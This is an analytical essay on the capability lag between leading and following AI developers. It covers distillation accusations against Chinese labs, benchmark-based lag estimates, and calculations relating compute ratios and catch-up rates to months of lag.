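Guo and colleagues report that R1's post-training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. A follower that skipped post-training entirely would have saved that 5%, and any larger saving has to come from using a smaller or less thoroughly pretrained base. If the leader had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the same s would give twice the multiplier. This assumes that a follower can learn from the leader's answers everything reinforcement learning taught the leader's model, which is probably too generous.

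### Reinforcement learning and the teacher's ceiling

Further reinforcement learning can substantially improve DeepSeek's students, but it doesn't always. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it raised the 7-billion-parameter student from 55.5% to 69.8% on AIME 2024, as high as the distilled model with twice its parameters. A similar step raised the smallest student from 28.9% to 43.1%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports that a different model, made by applying reinforcement learning to the 7-billion-parameter student, scored 53.0%, which was no better than the student itself within the margin of error.

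A follower needs training environments to teach a model to use tools, write software over many hours or operate a computer. Epoch AI, citing Nathan Lambert of the Interconnects newsletter, argues that distillation alone isn't enough and that followers will still have to build the infrastructure and run the training. The leader's model can help by writing practice tasks or grading answers, but the follower pays for the compute.

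The student also can't learn from an answer that the teacher never gives. It can do slightly better than the teacher's average by training only on the teacher's best attempts. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on a single try but 90.0% when allowed 64 tries, so a filtered dataset contains solutions that R1 usually misses. In some of the runs by Busbridge and colleagues, the student even reached a lower loss than the teacher. These gains are too small for a follower to overtake a leader that keeps improving. To do that, the follower would have to add reinforcement learning or better methods of its own.

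### Accusations and replies

In February 2026 OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had distilled its models over the previous year. DeepSeek had not commented publicly when CNN published Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching its terms of service by training their models on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which isn't available in China.

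The table lists the volumes that Anthropic alleges. Epoch AI uses Lambert's assumption of 10,000 tokens per exchange, so the volumes can be compared with the 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Multiple of the R1 dataset | Skills allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.3 | reasoning, grading answers |
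| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8 | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | 30 | coding, tool use |

If these figures are right, MiniMax collected far more than it needed for a large improvement, and Lambert thinks a dataset of roughly this size could "meaningfully improve" post-training. DeepSeek collected too little for Claude's outputs to explain much of its success, although a few thousand good grades or examples can matter more than one would expect from their number. Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, attributes each campaign with high confidence, partly based on request data that outsiders can't check.

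In July researchers objected to American officials' claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, saying they saw no evidence of distillation (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). By late October Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese developers (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

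Followers learn from leaders' models even without deliberately collecting their outputs, because many of those outputs are on the web. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek used no synthetic data to pretrain its base model, but that some web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Epoch AI describes a method that infers whose outputs a model was trained on from the words and phrases it overuses. It suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but there are also suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Similar style is therefore weak evidence of deliberate copying.

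### What governments and leaders have done

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The advisory also lists the American models each company targeted, according to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The agencies claim that distillation forms the core of these companies' strategy and makes development significantly faster and cheaper. According to EconoTimes, neither the advisory nor Anthropic's disclosures quantify distillation's role in China's AI industry, so they don't help narrow the range for m.

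The next day, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. American companies do use it, but mostly on their own models, and the advisory's allegations are not about that practice.

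The two governments had already discussed the matter in July, when American officials warned that some collection of outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Chinese officials said they were open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments. Reuters notes that distillation isn't illegal. Its review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that the practice had spread, with Beijing's encouragement, from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use.

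In mid-November the US government announced further limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for such limits, because extracting capabilities at scale takes advanced chips. Training a model with as many active parameters as R1 for three passes over 130 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of the estimate for R1, so a chip shortage would barely slow that step. It would slow the pretraining and reinforcement learning that a competitive model also needs, so the calculation supports only part of Anthropic's argument. Reuters concludes instead that distillation could undercut the chip limits. Both can be true if distillation lets a follower do more with the chips it has.

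Anthropic has responded by building systems that detect distillation, tightening checks on some accounts and sharing data with other developers. It is also working on ways to make its models' outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The speed of distillers will be a problem for any defence that relies on detection. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

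Epoch AI points out that leaders can also withhold their best models or offer them only to selected customers. If a leader releases each model six months after finishing it, a follower that depends on distillation is at least six months behind, however large m is. But the leader gives up six months of sales from its best model, and those sales help pay for the compute that keeps it ahead.

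## How large have the gaps been, and which savings explain them?

Most measurements of the calendar lag compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one. Because the strongest open-weight models now come mainly from Chinese developers, people often treat these figures as the lag between China and the United States. The two lags were nearly the same in spring 2026. On 20 April, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the ECI, and Alibaba released a preview of its closed Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2.

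Epoch AI measures the lag for each day by taking the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and finding the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test significance, it resamples the benchmark scores many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts the open model as level if it wins in at least 5% of the resamples. The lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. It would be six months if the open model's score simply had to be higher.

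The six-month figure fits the index better. The average gap in score was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, as estimated by Epoch AI. Kimi K2.6 was also at least five months behind on the day it came out, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score by 18 November 2025, with 153.5. The lag then grows by a month every month until a better open model appears, so a daily average is longer than a figure taken only on release days.

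Other groups use different tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyberattack tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) charts the lag using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of about ten benchmarks. According to Inc. Russia, the US standards institute NIST judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its overall ability. Mozilla estimated the lag from a fit to METR's time horizons, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

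| Measured by | Follower | Test | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | open-weight models | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | open-weight models | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro | overall ability | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
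| AISI | GLM-5.2 | narrow cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | long cyber exercises | July 2026 | 7 months |
| Mozilla | open-weight models | time horizon | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | open-weight models | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

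Followers have lagged leaders by about three to eight months, and much of the variation comes from what each test covers. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on narrow tasks, but matched only Opus 4.5, then seven months old, on long exercises. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to single figures because they hide which abilities differ.

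The trend isn't clear either. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag on the ECI rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from between 6 and 10 months for earlier open models to between 4 and 7. Both changes are about as large as the differences between methods.

A short lag can also come with a large capability gap. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2, released two months later, matched models from before the jump. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that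 Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a set of cyber tests in July, when the top American models averaged 76.2%.

Scores on a single benchmark can give the opposite impression. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by 3% in early October, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The 3% compares LiveBench scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100, which is 14% more than the 16.6 points for Anthropic's. Converting either percentage into months would require knowing how fast the best LiveBench score rises.

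Mozilla's estimate is fragile. In its fit, the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in under a year, but the compute figures give no reason to expect that. Mozilla also promotes open models, and its comparison assumes that users rely on someone else to host them. On its own chart, the best open model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip is 23 points below.

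Private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen, give longer lags. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from how the models are tested. People who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosts to protect their questions, and a host may serve a worse version of the model than its developer does. If the whole difference were real, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would become nearly eight, the same as NIST's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI agrees that its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because leading developers don't always release their best models.

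The newest estimate, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), projected in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and action against distillation. Nine months would be at or just above the top of the range measured so far.

### How fast the compute for a given score falls

The lag reflects everything that helps or hurts a follower. Catch-up algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, is a closer measure of the savings. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

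Scher took scores from the Artificial Analysis index and compute estimates from Epoch AI, keeping only the estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident or likely. For each score threshold from 5 to 65, in steps of five, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly saving at that threshold. The median saving across thresholds was 16-fold per year. An average weighted towards thresholds with more data was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

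The individual slopes vary widely, with the compute needed falling 9-fold a year at a score of 20, 210-fold at 25, 30,000-fold at 45 and only 2-fold at 50. Scher explains that such extremes can arise when the first model to reach a score used far more compute than it needed, rather than from a sudden improvement in methods. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 45, with a very large training run, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute.

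As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23, or 11 times less, and scored higher. An 11-fold saving would take 7.1 months at a rate of 60 times a year and 10.4 months at 16 times a year. One pair can't confirm a trend, and Scher chose these two partly because both were close to the best available for their compute. The older model also used a lot of training compute for its size, at 250 tokens per parameter, which made the saving larger. The newer model wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, so the extra compute needed to run it offset some of the saving in training.

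One commenter on Scher's analysis argued that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 drove the results and that both had been trained inefficiently. Scher removed them and got a weighted average of 44 times and a median of 16. The commenter withdrew the claim but thought the drop from 57 was still significant, and suggested separate estimates for catching up with wasteful leaders and with efficient ones. A follower can achieve the saving more easily when the leader has wasted compute.

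The same commenter argued that a method whose results run from 2 to 30,000 isn't reliable. Scher agreed that no single number deserves much confidence, but replied that even the low results mostly exceed the threefold figure he had previously believed. He also accepted that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time, both of which inflate the rate. They disagreed about reasoning models. The commenter saw them as saving compute in training by using more when the model runs, whereas Scher saw the switch to reasoning as ordinary algorithmic progress. Scher is right for a follower that only needs to match a score, but the commenter's point is stronger for one that has to serve millions of users cheaply.

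From this evidence, Scher estimated the rate at a factor of about 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. He noted that the price of a given level of performance fell more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one careful study, and took this as weak evidence for a lower rate.

Ho and colleagues made several estimates of the same kind of progress. Their main method uses k, the gain in capability from compute within a model family. They subtract the gain that extra compute explains from the yearly rise of the best models, and convert the remainder back into compute:

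$$\text{saving per year} = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta b}{k}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 6$$

where Δb is the yearly gain at constant compute. The range is 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. When they instead tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, whether or not these were the most capable, they got 9 times a year. Their appendix uses almost the same direct method as Scher and gives a median of about 10, with individual values from 2 to 400.

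Ho and colleagues consider the direct estimates less reliable. They also left distilled models out of their main analysis, because part of the compute behind such a model went into its teacher. Scher objects that their preferred method uses just 12 models, fewer than the direct method, and he sees no reason to exclude distilled models when measuring catch-up. He is right about distilled models for this purpose, because a follower that can distil benefits from doing so. But a rate that includes distillation measures what followers can do once a leader exists, and shouldn't be used to predict how fast the leader will improve.

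### Scher's forecast for September 2026

Scher made a forecast to test his estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after a training run of about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 the smallest training run to reach 65 would have used about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The main commenter forecast 3 × 10^23, with a narrower interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

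The forecast seems to have no published resolution, and it has become harder to check because Artificial Analysis has since moved its index to a new version with different tests. Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's model from September 2026, scores only 53 on the new version, so a score of 65 on the old one has no simple equivalent. To check the forecast, someone would have to run new small models on the old tests.

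The ECI gives a rough hint. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, uses about 3 billion parameters for each token and scored 144.9. DeepSeek-V3.2, the December 2025 successor to the model in the forecast, scored 146.5. If Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5 Flash on as much text as Qwen3-30B-A3B, training took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of what DeepSeek used. That is inside both intervals seven months before the deadline, though the score is slightly lower and the amount of text is a guess.

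### What the catch-up rate implies for the lag

A catch-up rate can be turned into a lag in the same way as growth in effective compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls K-fold a year once a leader has reached it, and the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year. A follower with 1/r of the leader's current compute matches what the leader could do τ years ago if

$$\frac{5^{\tau}}{r} = \frac{1}{K^{\tau}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = \frac{\ln r}{\ln (5K)}$$

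If K is 3, the rate for methods that leader and follower share, this gives the ten months calculated earlier. A higher K means that the follower also saves compute by copying the leader, distilling its models or avoiding its waste. By the time the follower catches up, these extra savings have multiplied its efficiency by m = (K/3)^τ.

| Catch-up rate per year (K) | Basis | Lag at r = 10 | Implied m |
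|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | shared methods only | 10 months | 1.0 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 8 months | 1.6 |
| 10 | Ho and colleagues, direct median | 7 months | 2.0 |
| 16 | Scher, median | 6 months | 2.4 |
| 20 | Scher, overall judgement | 6 months | 2.6 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 5 months | 3.4 |
| 200 | top of Scher's interval | 4 months | 4.1 |

Even very fast catch-up yields only a modest multiplier, because a follower that is months behind has had little time to accumulate savings. A rate of 20 times a year would erase a tenfold difference in compute after nine months if the leader stood still. But the leader's compute keeps growing, and the follower ends up six months behind. That agrees with the stricter version of Epoch AI's lag, though the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Scher's data and Epoch AI's index include many of the same models.

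The result also depends on how fast the leader's compute grows. The largest training runs grow fivefold a year, but the most capable model isn't always the largest. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took only about three times as much compute as GPT-4 had 29 months earlier, which is 1.6-fold growth a year. At that pace, a rate of 20 times would leave the follower eight months behind.

### Whether copying offsets a tenfold difference

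In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI describes a third way for followers to catch up, besides copying and distilling: inventing better methods than the leader. A shortage of compute encourages developers to try risky ideas that would save a lot of it, and a small run wastes less compute if it fails. DeepSeek has come up with influential methods this way. But testing ideas also takes compute, and Epoch AI points out that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

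Epoch AI concluded that followers have no advantage in inventing new methods, that copying methods helps both sides, and that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold difference in compute several-fold without closing it. It did not rule out a breakthrough that would change this. It also guessed that the ratio between American and Chinese developers' overall compute had stayed roughly the same, which would explain why the capability gap had also stayed roughly the same. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening.

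In Epoch AI's example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. On the index, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, matching Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 months earlier, in November 2025. With a tenfold compute ratio and 15-fold growth in effective compute, the lag formula gives m = 3.7. This supports both halves of Epoch AI's verdict, since Zhipu seems to have saved several-fold and still trailed.

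The calculation assumes that Anthropic used ten times as much training compute as Zhipu, but Epoch AI's figure covers all spending. Anthropic has many more customers to serve, which may leave a smaller share of its budget for training. Zhipu's training compute could then have been a larger fraction of Anthropic's than its budget suggests, and its savings would have been less than 3.7-fold.

### The same lag from different causes

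The lag depends only on the ratio r/m, so the same lag can result from a small difference in compute or a large saving. The table gives the savings that three lags would require if effective compute grew 15-fold a year.

| Measured lag | r/m | m if r = 5 | m if r = 10 | m if r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 8 months | 6.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

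A follower four months behind could have a tenth of the leader's compute and a fourfold saving, or 40% of its compute and no saving. A required saving below 1 means the follower is less efficient than the leader. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute (r = 10), the required saving is 4.1 at the shortest lag and 1.6 at the longest, so the choice of benchmark used to measure the lag matters about as much as anything a follower might copy.

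The gap in points suggests even smaller savings. The ECI and the Ho index are the same measure in different units. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by 1.05 units on the Ho index and 24 points on the ECI, so one unit is about 23 points. A developer with a tenth of the compute and the same methods scores 0.39 units lower, or 9 points. The average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. On this calculation, a follower with a tenth of the compute has saved almost nothing.

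Both calculations use Epoch AI's data for the same months, but one gives m = 4 and the other m = 1.25. Part of the difference comes from the lenient test behind the four-month lag, and the rest comes from the growth rate. With k at 0.168, effective compute must grow about 38-fold a year for the index to rise 14 points a year, whereas the formula uses 15-fold growth. With 38-fold growth and the six-month lag, m is 1.6. If the ratio really is ten, the evidence for open-weight models as a group suggests a saving of about one to four times, and the lower half of that range fits the index better.

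A ratio of ten is an assumption, because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for GPT-5.2 and the closed models that led after it, against which the 2026 lags are measured. The latest leader with an estimate is GPT-5, which took 11 to 16 times as much compute as the Chinese open-weight models released around the turn of the year, and the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. If the leaders have since pulled further ahead in compute, the followers' savings must be larger.

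### Rival explanations

The published estimates mostly count pretraining, which has become a smaller share of leading developers' compute. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic taken together. In early 2024 the two companies put about 5% of their compute into post-training and 67% into pretraining, and for late 2026 SemiAnalysis projected 55% and 7%. A follower with a tenth of the leader's pretraining compute could therefore have a twentieth or a fifth of its total compute, and nobody outside the companies knows which. These shares also include experiments, so they don't directly show how much compute went into any one model.

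Models that don't reason at length have gained only 6 ECI points a year since September 2024, less than half the frontier's pace. Most of the difference came from training models to reason at length, which took little compute at first, so followers could do it too. From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, the training compute of the strongest Chinese open-weight models grew only about 1.8 times, but their ECI score rose by 15 points. With k at 0.168, the extra compute explains about 2 of those points. The other 13 came from reasoning, better data, better methods and perhaps distillation, whose effects can't be separated using the index. If the early gains from reasoning are the main cause, the lag should lengthen once leaders put far more compute into reinforcement learning than followers can.

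**Tuning to benchmarks.** Training on questions like those in public tests produces scores that overstate a model's ability, which shortens the measured lag without saving any compute. The comparison with private benchmarks suggests that this tuning and degraded hosting could together account for nearly half of the true gap. Scher's catch-up rates have the same problem, as he acknowledges.

A new training run takes about three months, so that delay could account for almost all of a four-month lag, and lack of compute for very little. The 8-point gap is evidence against this, because the frontier advances only 3.5 points in three months.

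These explanations lead to different predictions, so better data could distinguish them. The most useful data would be the training compute of leading and following models released at about the same time, divided into pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. MiniMax and Zhipu have disclosed their budgets, but the leading developers have not disclosed their models' compute. Even one reliable figure for a 2026 leader would rule out many of the combinations in the table.

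To measure tuning, evaluators could give new questions to open and closed models in the same week, running each model through its own developer's service. Tuning would be a minor factor if the lag on the new questions stayed at four months, but if the lag doubled, most of the apparent saving at r = 10 would disappear.

Separating the effect of distillation from that of gains that take little compute requires a case where followers lose access to leaders' outputs but keep their chips. The American campaign against distillation may provide one, though chip limits tightened at nearly the same time and would have to be ruled out as a cause. If distillation was helping followers, they should fall further behind in the skills that Anthropic says its rivals targeted, such as coding and tool use, than in skills that nobody distilled. If they fell behind equally in all skills, limited compute would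 be the more likely cause, and if they didn't fall behind in any, they had probably learned the methods themselves.
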